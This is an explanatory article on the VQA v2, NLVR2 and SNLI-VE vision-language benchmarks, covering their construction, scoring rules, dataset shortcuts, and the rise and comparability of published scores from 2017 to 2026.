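# VQA v2, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE: what gains on these vision-language benchmarks show

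## The three benchmarks: tasks, data and scoring

VQA v2, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE are public benchmarks for vision-language models, AI models that take both images and text as input. Each benchmark has a fixed set of test items with reference answers and a rule for scoring a model's answers. VQA v2 came out in 2017, and the other two were out by 2019. Researchers ranked new models on them, often by margins of a point or less. How much such a margin can show depends on what the test items contain and how the answers are scored.

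In VQA v2, the second version of a dataset for "visual question answering", a model receives a photo and a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and returns a short answer. In NLVR2 (Natural Language Visual Reasoning for Real), the model receives two photos and a sentence, such as "There are two trains in total traveling in the same direction", and labels the sentence true or false of the pair. SNLI-VE is named after the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and "visual entailment", the question of whether an image supports a sentence. One item pairs a photo of children on sand with the sentence "Two children are swimming in the ocean." The correct label is "contradiction", because the photo is enough to conclude that the sentence is false.

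### Why researchers wanted tasks that need both inputs

Before 2015, a popular way to test systems on images and language together was captioning, in which a system writes a sentence describing a photo. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced the first visual question answering dataset in *VQA*, partly because they were dissatisfied with captioning. They wanted a task that draws on more than one field of AI and has a clear numerical score. A system could produce reasonable captions from a coarse idea of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow one another, and grading captions automatically was an unsolved problem.

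Questions about photos can cover background details that a general caption would leave out. People also answer them briefly. Of the answers collected for real photos, 89% were a single word, which a program can check by comparing strings.

Agrawal and colleagues also wanted every question to require the image. For example, nobody can say what a mustache in a particular photo is made of without looking at the photo. A right answer is evidence that a model combined image and text only if neither input is enough on its own. This condition can fail because of a language prior, a regularity that lets a model guess the answer from the wording. More generally, a shortcut is any pattern in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested.

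The two later benchmarks, NLVR2 and SNLI-VE, grew out of criticism of existing tests. Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, who built NLVR2, thought that the common datasets mostly asked models to identify objects and their properties. Some datasets required longer chains of reasoning, but they used computer-generated images or sentences and so had little variety. The questions in CLEVR, the best known of these, use a vocabulary of 87 words. Xie, Lai and colleagues, who built SNLI-VE, made the same complaint about CLEVR and also objected that yes/no questions in VQA v2 don't allow for cases where the photo does not settle the answer.

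### VQA v2: one question, two photos

The first VQA dataset has 204,721 photos from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes containing several objects, and 614,163 questions, three per photo. It also has clip-art scenes, which don't affect the scores discussed here. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the questions. Agrawal and colleagues tested instructions that asked for questions a toddler, an alien or a smart robot would find hard, and the robot version produced the most interesting and diverse questions. The final instructions told workers to stump a robot that could already recognise objects, places, colours and facial expressions, using a question any person could easily answer from the picture. Ten other people then answered each question in a brief phrase.

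Workers wrote these questions while looking at the photo, so they tended to ask about things they could see. For example, people have little reason to ask whether there is a clock tower in a photo without one. Peng Zhang and colleagues had named this visual priming bias, and Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) measured its effect in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. On questions that start with "Do you see a", always answering "yes", without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image, gives a VQA accuracy of 87%. The problem was milder for questions with a wider range of possible answers. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting "How many".

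Thinning out the common answers until all answers were about equally frequent would not have stopped programs from guessing answers from the question alone, as Goyal and colleagues explain. In the first dataset, questions starting "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and questions starting "Is the man standing" had the answer "no" 69% of the time. Suppose a dataset had a hundred clock questions, all answered "yes", and a hundred standing questions, all answered "no". The two answers would be equally frequent, but a program that read only the first three words of each question could still score 100%. Evening out P(A), the distribution of answers over the whole dataset, need not even out P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, which a program that ignores the image relies on.

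Goyal and colleagues tried to balance VQA v2 question by question. Given a photo, a question and its answer, they looked for a similar photo for which the same question has a different answer. The two photos form a complementary pair. A program that receives only the question must give the same answer for both photos, so it gets at least one wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had earlier balanced yes/no questions about clip-art scenes by asking people to edit the scene until the answer changed. Photographs are hard to edit this way, so Goyal and colleagues had to find a suitable photo already in COCO. They ran every photo through VGGNet, an image-recognition network, and used the output of its next-to-last layer as a numerical description of the photo. For each original photo, they selected the 24 photos with the closest descriptions. A worker saw these with the question and its original answer,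 and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer.

A question "made sense" for a new photo if whatever it took for granted was true of that photo. For example, "What is the woman doing?" requires a woman in the photo. Workers had to show in a qualification test that they understood this rule. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen photo, and their most common answer became A′. Because the neighbours are photos that an image-recognition network represents similarly, the two photos in a pair tend to differ in something fairly subtle, which makes the pairs hard for any model that represents images in a similar way.

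For 22% of the questions, about 135,000, workers chose the option "not possible". Often the object in question was small, and photos that resembled the original overall did not contain it. In other cases, photos with a different answer were rare or perhaps nonexistent. COCO has few photos of bananas that are not yellow, and Goyal and colleagues doubted that it has any photo in which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes".

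The unpaired fifth of the questions is therefore not a random sample. Some of them are the questions whose wording most strongly suggests the answer, and a language prior still works on those. Some of the pairs are also flawed. In about 9% of cases, the ten new answerers still settled on the original answer, because they disagreed with the person who picked the photo or because that person had made a mistake.

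Goyal and colleagues describe VQA v2 as significantly more balanced than the original dataset, though not perfectly balanced. Entropy, which measures how evenly the answers are spread, rose by 56% when averaged over question types. Around 479,000 questions gained a second photo, and the new dataset is nearly twice the size of the old one. The VQA project's home page lists 1,105,904 questions in the April 2017 release, counting a question asked about two photos as two questions.

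### How VQA accuracy gives credit

Ten people do not always agree on an answer, and the scoring rule turns their disagreement into partial credit. In its basic form, the credit for one answer is

accuracy = min(matches / 3, 1)

where "matches" is the number of people who gave exactly that answer. Three matches would then earn full credit, and many short descriptions of the rule stop there. The official program adds a step. As VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains, it applies the formula to every possible set of nine people out of the ten and averages the ten results. The purpose is to put machines on the same footing as people, since a person who belongs to the ten has only nine others to agree with.

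The averaging changes the numbers. If k of the ten people gave the model's answer, then k of the ten sets each leave out one of those people and contain k − 1 matches, while the other 10 − k sets contain all k.

| Matches among ten people | Sets that leave out a matching person | Credit in those sets | Remaining sets | Credit in those sets | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 10 | 0 | 0 |
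| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 8 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 7 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 4 or more | 1 | 6 or fewer | 1 | 1 |

Full credit thus takes four matches. The score on the whole test set is the mean credit over all questions, written as a percentage.

*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the rule with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four people answered "diced", two "cubed", two "squares", one "with knife", and one gave something else. A model that outputs "diced" gets 1. A model that outputs "cubed" gets 2/3 in the eight sets that include both "cubed" answers and 1/3 in the two sets that include only one, which averages to 0.6. "With knife" gets 0.3, and an answer that nobody gave gets 0, even if it is sensible.

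Before comparing strings, the program puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, drops articles and most punctuation, and restores missing apostrophes. It does not merge synonyms. Agrawal and colleagues chose not to use softer measures of word similarity because these often group words that the test should separate, such as "left" and "right". That is a good reason, but exact matching also separates answers that mean nearly the same thing, such as "diced" and "cubed", and one of these scores 0.4 more than the other. A model that learns to prefer a four-vote wording over a two-vote wording on one question in forty gains a full point of VQA accuracy without recognising anything new in any photo.

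Partial credit also makes complementary pairs a weaker check on blind programs. A blind program must give the same answer for both photos, but it can earn credit on both. If its answer is popular enough to earn full credit on the first photo and two people also gave it for the second, the program scores 1.6 out of 2.

On VQA v2, if people split six to four on a yes/no question, both answers get full credit. If no answer got four votes, no model can earn full credit on that question, so even a perfect model would score below 100% overall. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten people gave the same answer for only 33% of VQA v2 questions.

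The scoring program has changed once in a way that can affect small margins. On the page for the 2021 VQA Challenge, the annual competition on the dataset, VQA (2021) announced a fix for a minor bug in how the program processed answers and warned that new scores could differ from old ones by about 0.1 points.

### NLVR2: one sentence, four pairs of photos

VQA v2 corrected imbalances in an existing dataset, while *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) built balancing into the step where people wrote the sentences for NLVR2.

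The sentence writers needed photos that resembled each other and had enough going on in them to be worth comparing, since a lone beetle on a plain background gives a writer little to describe. The NLVR2 team chose 124 categories from ImageNet, a large catalogue of labelled images, and kept to things that often appear in rich settings (acorns tend to appear with other acorns, whereas a seawall is nearly always alone). They searched Google Images for groups and activities, with phrases such as "two acorns", "group of cups" or "beagles eating". For each promising result, they used Google's similar-image tool to collect a set of up to sixteen. Crowdworkers removed collages, artwork and images that did not show the category, and marked those they found uninteresting. The writers received the best eight images from each remaining set.

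A program split the eight images at random into four pairs. The writer chose two of the pairs and wrote one sentence that is true of both chosen pairs and false of the other two. Writers chose the pairs themselves because a random choice sometimes made the task too hard to complete. The images were paired to encourage sentences that compare two scenes or count across them. NLVR2 uses web photos, while the same team's earlier version, NLVR, used generated images of simple shapes.

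Each writing task in NLVR2 produces four test items with the same sentence, which is true for two and false for the other two. The sentence alone therefore gives a model no clue to the right answer. VQA v2's complementary pairs follow the same principle, but in NLVR2 it covers the whole dataset by design.

To validate each item, a worker saw one image pair with its sentence, without the other three pairs, and labelled it true or false. Suhr and colleagues kept the item only if this label matched the writer's, which removed 8.5% of the items that nobody had reported as nonsensical. In 11.5% of cases the validator was also the writer. For each development and test item, they collected four more judgements and dropped the item if two or more differed from the existing label. After these steps, a sentence has on average 3.6 of its original four pairs left. The labels are still close to balanced,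 with slightly more true than false.

NLVR2 is scored on accuracy and consistency. Accuracy is the share of items a model labels correctly, and random guessing gets about 50%. Consistency is the share of sentences for which the model labels every image pair correctly. A model that gets three out of four pairs right for every sentence has an accuracy of 75% and a consistency of zero.

The gap between accuracy and consistency also depends on how errors are spread across sentences. If errors were independent and every sentence had four pairs, 80% accuracy would give a consistency of 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and 81% accuracy would give about 43%. A one-point gain in accuracy would then raise consistency by about two points, so gains in the two scores are not directly comparable. A model that ignores its input and always answers "true" still gets 4.2% consistency on the public test set, because validation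 left about one sentence in 24 with only true pairs.

Suhr and colleagues analyzed the language in a sample of 800 sentences. Exact numbers appear in 41% of them, against 11.5% of a sample of VQA questions, and comparisons such as "more than" appear in 8%, against 1%. The reasoning across images is simpler than the design might suggest. In a subset of 200 sentences, 39.5% only state something that must be true somewhere in the pair, such as one sliding door being closed, and 6% compare properties of the two images.

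NLVR2 uses real photos, so the team could not control what was in the images, and some shortcuts got through. The guidelines told writers not to mention an object that appears only in the chosen pairs. Where a writer did so anyway, a model can label the false pairs by noticing that the object is missing, though it still has to check the rest of the sentence on the true pairs. About 13% of a sample of 100 sentences broke the guidelines, most often in this way. The public test set, as shown on Hugging Face, includes the sentence "There is an empty glass", which requires little more than finding a glass and checking whether anything is in it.

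Most NLVR2 sentences still appear with both labels after validation, but the procedure doesn't ensure that each image pair does, so some pairs could suggest the label "true" regardless of the sentence. Suhr and Artzi (2019), in *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis*, concluded that some such bias probably exists. They identified a part of the test data that is robust to it, and the models available in 2019 still performed relatively well on that part.

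### SNLI-VE: photos in place of captions

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entailment*, built SNLI-VE by joining two existing collections, Flickr30k and SNLI, without writing any new sentences. Flickr30k has 31,783 photos of everyday events with five captions each. SNLI is a large dataset for textual entailment, the task of deciding what follows from a given text. To create it, crowdworkers read Flickr30k captions without seeing the photos. For each caption they wrote sentences that follow from it, sentences that conflict with it, and sentences that it leaves open. The caption is called the premise, meaning the given evidence, and the new sentence is called the hypothesis.

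Every SNLI caption belongs to a known photo. Xie and colleagues took each pair of caption and hypothesis on whose label a majority of annotators agreed, removed the caption, and put the photo in its place. The hypothesis and its label stayed as they were. The three labels now read as follows:

- Entailment: the photo contains enough evidence to conclude that the hypothesis is true.
- Contradiction: the photo contains enough evidence to conclude that the hypothesis is false.
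- Neutral: the photo does not contain enough evidence for either conclusion.

Whether the old labels remain right after the swap is a fair question, and the answer differs by label. In an earlier paper, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Entailment Task for Visually-Grounded Language Learning*, argued that entailment is safe. The photo supports its caption, the caption supports the hypothesis, and so the photo supports the hypothesis. (This assumes an accurate caption.)

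No such chain protects the neutral and contradiction labels, because a photo shows much more than its caption mentions. For example, given only the caption "A man plays guitar", the hypothesis "The man is wearing a hat" is neutral. If the photo shows his head, the correct label becomes entailment or contradiction. A contradiction label can also become wrong if the photo contains a second person who fits the hypothesis. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that labels could change but considered the changes tolerable, citing a 2018 study in which Hoa Vu and colleagues gave models both image and caption as evidence.

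The swap created another problem, which Xie and colleagues did fix. SNLI was split into training, validation and test data without regard to which photo a caption came from. This had done little harm with captions, but once photos replaced them, every image in the validation and test sets would also have appeared in training, and a model could have benefited from having seen the same photo with other sentences. They therefore split the data again by image, following a published split of Flickr30k, so that each photo belongs to only one part. The training set has 29,783 photos, and the validation and test sets have 1,000 each. The three labels are almost equally common in each part. The test set has 5,973 entailment, 5,964 neutral and 5,964 contradiction items, and the score is accuracy, so guessing at random gives about 33%.

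The SNLI-VE test set has 17,901 items but only 1,000 photos, or about 18 sentences per photo. A model that misreads one photo can therefore get several items wrong, and the test set is less varied than its size suggests.

SNLI-VE controls for guessing from the image alone, whereas NLVR2 controls for guessing from the text alone. Each SNLI-VE photo appears with hypotheses of all three labels, so the image by itself is nearly useless for guessing. The hypothesis by itself can still help a model guess the label, because each hypothesis keeps the single label its writer intended, while in VQA v2 and NLVR2 the same words recur with different images and different right answers. People asked to write a false sentence tend to use different words from people asked to write a true one, and SNLI-VE inherited these patterns unchanged from SNLI. Xie and colleagues knew this but decided not to rewrite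 the sentences. They published the score of a model that sees only the hypothesis, 67%, as the baseline that any serious model has to beat.

### Test sets and hidden labels

The VQA organisers publish answers for the training and validation questions only. To get a test score, researchers upload a model's answers to a server that limits the number of submissions. If the test answers were public, researchers could score as many versions of a model as they liked and report the best.

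The VQA v2 test set has four parts, a scheme taken from COCO. Test-dev is for debugging and experiments. Test-standard is for the results that papers are supposed to report and compare. Test-challenge decides the winners of the annual competition. Test-reserve is a check on overfitting, meaning scores that have risen because of repeated attempts at the same test questions. If a method does much better on test-standard than on test-reserve, the organisers investigate. They do not publish the test-reserve results, so readers cannot make that comparison. Many papers give test-dev scores, test-standard scores or both, and a difference between two papers means little unless both used the same part.

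NLVR2 has two test sets of almost equal size. Suhr and colleagues published Test-P with its labels. They held back Test-U when they released the dataset, and set up a procedure for evaluating models on Test-U. SNLI-VE has no hidden test set.

Published figures for the size of the VQA v2 test set differ. Goyal and colleagues gave about 453,000 items in their paper, which preceded the final release. Xie and colleagues gave 555,187 in a table comparing datasets. The VQA project's download page lists 447,793 questions, as does its GitHub repository. Xie and colleagues apparently counted test-dev twice, since a Hugging Face dataset page puts test-dev at 107,394 questions, and 447,793 plus 107,394 is exactly 555,187. The table below uses the project's own figures, except for the test-dev count, which comes from Hugging Face because the project's download page does not list it.

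| Benchmark | Split | Test items | Images or sentences | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 | Training | 443,757 | 82,783 photos | Public |
| VQA v2 | Validation | 214,354 | 40,504 photos | Public |
| VQA v2 | Test, all four parts | 447,793 | 81,434 photos | Hidden |
| VQA v2 | Test-dev alone | 107,394 | 36,807 photos | Hidden |
| NLVR2 | Training | 86,373 | 23,671 sentences | Public |
| NLVR2 | Development | 6,982 | 2,018 sentences | Public |
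| NLVR2 | Test-P | 6,967 | 1,995 sentences | Public |
| NLVR2 | Test-U | 6,970 | 1,996 sentences | Hidden at release |
| SNLI-VE | Training | 529,527 | 29,783 photos | Public |
| SNLI-VE | Validation | 17,858 | 1,000 photos | Public |
| SNLI-VE | Test | 17,901 | 1,000 photos | Public |

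## The published scores from 2017 to 2026

The best published scores on all three benchmarks rose by 20 points or more after 2017. The test-standard record on VQA v2 went from 62.27 to 84.03 in about five years. NLVR2 accuracy went from about 54% to over 92%, and SNLI-VE accuracy from 71% to 91%. Much of the rise came in a few large steps, and most of these steps combined several changes. Nearly all the later models were pretrained, meaning they received general training on a large collection, usually of images with accompanying text. They were then normally fine-tuned, or trained further on one benchmark's own training set.

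### VQA v2

The scores below are for test-standard unless marked otherwise. Most come from Papers With Code 2's *Visual Question Answering (VQA) on VQA v2 test-std*, a community list built on the archive of an older site. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) published the scores for UNITER and their own model, OFA, in *OFA*. The PaLI-X score comes from another online list, Codesota's *VQA v2.0*, and the BRIDGE score comes from Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley (2025) in *Bridging Hidden States in Vision-Language Models*.

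| Year | Model | VQA accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MCB | 62.27 | Winner of the 2016 challenge, retrained on VQA v2 |
| 2017 | Up-Down | 70.34 (30 models) | Features of detected objects |
| 2019 | LXMERT | 72.5 | Pretraining on images with text |
| 2019 | UNITER | 74.0 | One network for image and text |
| 2021 | VinVL | 76.63 | New object detector, improved pretraining |
| 2021 | VinVL | 77.45 (10 models) | Averaging |
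| 2021 | SimVLM | 80.34 | 1.8 billion image-text pairs, no detector |
| 2022 | OFA | 82.0 | Many kinds of pretraining task, 930 million parameters |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | 84.03 | About 1.9 billion parameters |
| 2023 | PaLI-X | 86.1 (test-dev) | 55 billion parameters, wider mix of training tasks |
| 2025 | BRIDGE | 80.7 | New links between small image and text encoders |

MCB used an image-recognition network to describe the photo and chose among the 3,000 most frequent training answers. Up-Down, by Peter Anderson and colleagues, replaced that network with an object detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of photos with labelled boxes. The detector described each region that seemed to contain something separately. The eight-point gain from MCB to Up-Down overstates the detector's contribution, because Up-Down's score of 70.34 comes from an ensemble of 30 models trained with extra questions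 from Visual Genome. Papers With Code 2 does not mark the entry as an ensemble.

LXMERT and UNITER kept the detected regions and added pretraining. Both use a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to relate regions to words. During pretraining, the network learns to predict words missing from a caption and whether a sentence matches an image, so before fine-tuning it has already learned something about which words go with which things in photos.

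VinVL's developers trained a larger object detector on several collections of labelled boxes and fed its output to an improved version of an existing model, OSCAR. Together, the two changes raised the score by almost three points from OSCAR's 73.8.

VinVL's second entry, at 77.45, is an ensemble of ten models. An ensemble runs several trained models on the same question and combines their outputs, for example by averaging each model's probability for each answer. If seven models agree on the right answer and three give different wrong ones, the average favors the right answer. The ensemble scores 0.82 points higher than the single model, but it takes ten times the computation and adds no new method of reading images. ALBEF, a 2021 model listed at 76.04, trails the ensemble by 1.41 points, and more than half of that gap comes from ensembling.

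By 2021 several teams had dropped the detector. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Seeing Out of tHe bOx*, using a photo of a couple sitting on the shore beside a boat. A model given the boxes "man", "woman" and "boat" answered that the people were boating. Their model, SOHO, took in the whole image and answered "chatting". The usual detector also recognised only 1,600 kinds of object and 400 attributes, and was complicated to train together with the rest of the model. SOHO's gain on VQA v2 was a modest 0.56 points over the best earlier result in their comparison.

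The larger gains came with more data and bigger networks. Google's SimVLM, pretrained on 1.8 billion image-text pairs, scored 80.34 on VQA v2, and Microsoft's Florence, pretrained on 900 million, scored 80.36. Wang and colleagues then reached 82.0 with OFA using only 20 million pairs, but they also pretrained it on object detection, on locating the object a phrase describes and on visual question answering itself. The number of image-text pairs is thus a poor measure of how much relevant training a model has had.

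Image resolution can also affect scores, but a ranking doesn't show it. Microsoft's public versions of BEiT-3 for VQA v2 take photos at 480 by 480 pixels, up from 224 by 224 in pretraining, which gives small objects more pixels. *PaLI-X* (2023) describes how Google enlarged a model's components and widened its mix of training tasks at the same time.

### NLVR2

The best baseline in the paper that introduced NLVR2 scored 54.8% on Test-P and 53.5% on Test-U, according to Wizwand, an online collection of results. Always choosing the more common label would have scored almost as well on Test-U, at 51.4%. The SimVLM, VLMo, CoCa and UNITER figures below come from HyperAI's *Visual Reasoning On Nlvr2 Test*, which does not specify the part of the test set used.

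| Year | Model | Accuracy (%) | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best baseline in the founding paper | 54.8 | Test-P |
| 2019 | LXMERT | 76 | Test-U |
| 2019 | UNITER | 79.5 | Not stated |
| 2021 | ALBEF | 83.14 | Test-P |
| 2021 | SimVLM | 85.15 | Not stated |
| 2021 | VLMo | 86.86 | Not stated |
| 2022 | CoCa | 87.0 | Not stated |
| 2022 | BEiT-3 | 92.6 | Test-P |
| 2025 | BRIDGE | 82.87 | Test-P |

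LXMERT's gain of about 22 points on NLVR2 is the largest step on any of the three benchmarks. Its developers, Hao Tan and Mohit Bansal, attribute the gain to pretraining, and its size makes that easy to believe. NLVR2's training set is small for a network that must learn what objects look like, what the words for them are and how to count across two photos. LXMERT had already learned much of this in pretraining. It processes each photo separately with the sentence, and a small classifier combines the two results and outputs true or false.

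More pretraining data helped further, though by uneven amounts. ALBEF's Test-P score rose from 80.50% to 83.14% when its developers pretrained it on 14 million pairs instead of 4 million. BLIP, a related model, scored 82.50% with 14 million pairs in Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley's table and 83.09% with 129 million on HyperAI's list, a gain of about 0.6 points with nine times the data.

BRIDGE, the 2025 entry, scores well below the record, which it was not designed to beat. Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley added a few layers that let an image encoder and a text encoder exchange information, and compared the result with models of similar size. They conclude that BRIDGE outperforms comparable models. It does on the NLVR2 development split, with 83.04% against 82.67% for the next best model, but on Test-P it scores 82.87%, below ALBEF's 83.14%.

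### SNLI-VE

EVE, the model Xie and colleagues published with SNLI-VE, had a test accuracy of 71.16%, only about four points above the hypothesis-only baseline.

| Year | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | EVE | 71.16 | Attention over image and text, no image-text pretraining |
| 2019 | UNITER | 79.4 | Pretraining on images with text |
| 2021 | SOHO | 84.95 | Whole image in place of detected objects |
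| 2021 | SimVLM | 86.3 | 1.8 billion image-text pairs |
| 2021 | METER | 81.2 | Stronger ready-made image and text encoders |
| 2022 | OFA | 91.2 | Many kinds of pretraining task |
| 2026 | AVE | 80.3 | General models without fine-tuning |

Progress on SNLI-VE has been less orderly than on the other two benchmarks. Huang and colleagues claimed that SOHO gained 6.7 points on SNLI-VE, against 1.5 on NLVR2 Test-P. Measured from UNITER's 79.4%, the SNLI-VE gain would be about 5.5 points, which is still large. METER later beat UNITER by more than three points on VQA v2 but scored well below SOHO on SNLI-VE. If reading the whole image had made SOHO much better at judging sentences against photos in general, it should have had a similar advantage on VQA v2 and NLVR2.

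Wang and colleagues trained OFA in five sizes. The smallest, with 33 million parameters, has a VQA accuracy of 70.4, below UNITER's 74.0, but it scores 85.2% on SNLI-VE, almost six points above UNITER. A possible reason is in OFA's public training code. Its SNLI-VE data files include the original Flickr30k caption for each photo, and the code can prompt the model to judge whether the image and caption together imply the hypothesis. If the published scores come from that version, OFA was given the captions that the SNLI annotators read when they wrote and labelled the hypotheses. It would then be solving textual entailment with a photo as extra evidence, and its 91.2% would not be comparable with the score of a model given only the photo and the hypothesis.

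Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (*Atomic Visual Entailment*, 2026) still call OFA's result the strongest published. Their own method, AVE, reaches 80.3% using two general 8-billion-parameter models, without fine-tuning either. Each model judges both the whole hypothesis and a version broken into simple claims, with differently worded prompts, which gives 12 candidate answers per item. A small classifier, trained on about 38,000 SNLI-VE items, then picks the final label. The best single candidate alone is right 76.5% of the time.

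The classifier receives only the candidates' labels and scores, some measures of their agreement, the number of claims and the lengths of the texts, not the photo or the sentence. It still adds 3.8 points. Compared with a simple majority vote, it correctly identifies more of the neutral items (68.2% instead of 55.1%) and fewer of the contradictions. It has apparently learned when each candidate is reliable and how SNLI-VE separates "neutral" from the other labels, which raises the score but does not improve the system's visual perception.

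### Why scores under different protocols cannot be ranked together

A score's protocol consists of the training data, the test items and their labels, the prompt, and the number of models used. The difference between two scores measures a difference between models only if their protocols match, and the protocols of published scores often differ.

*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) cites a VQA accuracy of 75.2 for Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a general model that Meta released in 2024. VinVL scored higher in 2021. The OFA version with 182 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama's, also scores higher.

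Llama's lower score may reflect differences in training and answer format rather than a weaker understanding of photos. VinVL and OFA had a final round of training on hundreds of thousands of VQA v2 questions, with answers in the wording that the scoring program expects. Many fine-tuned models, including BRIDGE, can output only the most frequent training answers. A general model writes its own answer, which exact matching may reject even if it is correct.

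Pitta and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed Llama's accuracy on visual entailment. With a prompt that described the three labels but gave no examples, Llama got 44.5% right. Changing only the order of the labels in the prompt lowered this to 41.3%. After one pass through the training data, Llama got 83.3%. Because the gain was so large after so little training, much of it probably came from learning the task and its labels, but the experiment cannot separate that from better use of the image.

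The 83.3% is also hard to compare with scores on the original SNLI-VE. Pitta and colleagues used e-SNLI-VE, a version whose test labels other researchers had partly corrected by hand. They report that it beats the 80.9% scored there by OFA-X, a fine-tuned descendant of OFA. Both figures are far below the 91.2% that OFA itself scored on the original labels. Listing all three in one column would make OFA-X look ten points worse than OFA, although the two were tested against different labels.

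The choice between VQA v2's test-dev and test-standard sets matters less, but it can still reorder close entries. UNITER scores 73.8 on test-dev and 74.0 on test-standard, and SimVLM scores 80.0 and 80.3. Florence and SimVLM, which are adjacent on the test-standard list, are 0.02 points apart. VQA (2021) allowed ten uploads a day to test-dev, but only one a day and five in total per user to test-standard. Teams can therefore adjust a model to test-dev much more easily, which makes adaptive overfitting (overfitting through repeated attempts) a greater risk there.

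Validation scores differ more. Goyal and colleagues reported a validation score of 59.14 for MCB trained on the full VQA v2 training set, while its listed test-standard score is 62.27. For test submissions, teams usually train on the validation questions as well, which is legitimate and increases the number of training questions by almost half. Some also add questions from Visual Genome.

Online lists rarely record such details. Papers With Code 2 has a column for extra training data, but it marks both SimVLM and Florence "No", although their developers used 1.8 billion and 900 million image-text pairs. Scores for the same model name can also differ between sources. The list gives VLMo 81.3 and UNITER 73.4, while Wang and colleagues give 80.0 and 74.0, probably because teams revised their models and papers but kept the names. The 1.3-point difference between VLMo's scores is larger than the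 gap between many neighbouring entries.

LLM Stats' *VQAv2 (test)* leaderboard ranks Llama 3.2 11B first with 75.2, but it is the only model listed. Codesota lists three scores above PaLI-X's, the highest being 87.6 for Qwen2-VL 72B. It dates all three 2026, although the papers it cites for them are from 2024. The paper it cites for InternVL2-76B describes an earlier model, InternVL 1.5. The table above omits these three scores. Codesota also lists fine-tuned models together with general ones and with Flamingo, which scored 67.6 with 32 worked examples in the prompt.

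### Who still reports them

Few developers now compete on these benchmarks. The newest OpenAI and Google models on Codesota's list are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The highest score on the list is 83.1 for a 2025 model (BLIP3-o) and 80.0 for a 2026 model (ZAYA1-VL-8B). Both are below the 84.03 that BEiT-3 scored in 2022, but these are also general models, tested under different conditions. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of multimodal tests, describes a cycle in which models saturate a benchmark and researchers move on to a harder one. For general models, researchers now use MMMU and MMBench, which cover many more skills.

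Researchers still use VQA v2 to compare methods on a small scale. Wizwand's *Visual Question Answering on VQA v2.0* lists a February 2026 result of 57.03 for a method called InherNet, against 56.12 for a somewhat larger ordinary network. Both are below MCB's 2017 score. They would look poor on a general leaderboard, but the experiment compares two small networks.

Researchers also use NLVR2 for experiments. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) reports experiments with the 2019 model LXMERT on NLVR2, in which some training examples have only the photos or only the sentence. It measures cross-entropy, which penalises a model for being confident and wrong, rather than accuracy, and takes its test items from the development split.

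SNLI-VE is the most actively used of the three. Pitta and colleagues and Vethiappan and colleagues have worked with it, and *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) draws on its data. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) starts from it to study why people disagree about the right label and how their judgements change when an image replaces a caption.

VQA v2's server, which runs on the public AI competition platform EvalAI, was still accepting entries recently. Fein-Ashley and Fein-Ashley obtained test-dev and test-standard scores from it for a paper of November 2025. *Migration from Codalab to Codabench production server* (Letournel, 2026) announced that CodaLab, the platform that hosted the server for the first VQA dataset, had stopped processing submissions on 20 January 2026.

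### What caused the rise

Scores on VQA v2 rose by more than 20 points on the same test-standard questions. Sampling error, the uncertainty that comes from testing on a finite set of questions, is far too small to explain that rise. But a list of record holders cannot show how much each change contributed, because each team changed several things and started from what the others had published.

Comparisons within a single paper change fewer things at once. Goyal and colleagues trained MCB once on half of the balanced data and once on all of it, with no other differences, and its validation score rose from 56.08 to 59.14. Wang and colleagues' comparison of five sizes of OFA comes closest to a test of model size.

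| OFA version | Parameters | VQA v2 test-standard | SNLI-VE test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 33 million | 70.4 | 85.2 |
| Medium | 93 million | 75.5 | 87.0 |
| Base | 182 million | 78.1 | 89.2 |
| Large | 472 million | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Huge | 930 million | 82.0 | 91.2 |

VQA accuracy rises by 11.6 points from the smallest version of OFA to the largest, more than half the gap between MCB and OFA. The versions differ in more than size, since the larger ones also have a deeper image-processing network. The two largest both use ResNet152 and differ mainly in the size of the transformer. The larger of the two has twice as many parameters and scores 1.5 points higher on VQA v2 and one point higher on SNLI-VE.

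In BRIDGE, the training objectives alone account for 1.6 points of VQA accuracy, from 79.1 with the basic objective to 80.7 with all three. That is twice the gain from VinVL's ten-model average, but a reader can't distinguish the two kinds of improvement from the final scores alone. Such comparisons are also uncertain because training the same model again can give a slightly different score.

A 2020 entry on the Papers With Code list for VQA v2 scored 74.16 on test-standard as a single model with no vision-language pretraining, using image features from a regular grid of positions instead of detected objects. UNITER, which used both pretraining and detected objects, scored 74.0. Scores had risen when each of these two methods was introduced, but neither was necessary to reach that level, so the order of events is not enough to show what caused the gains.

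## How large a gain must be to exceed chance

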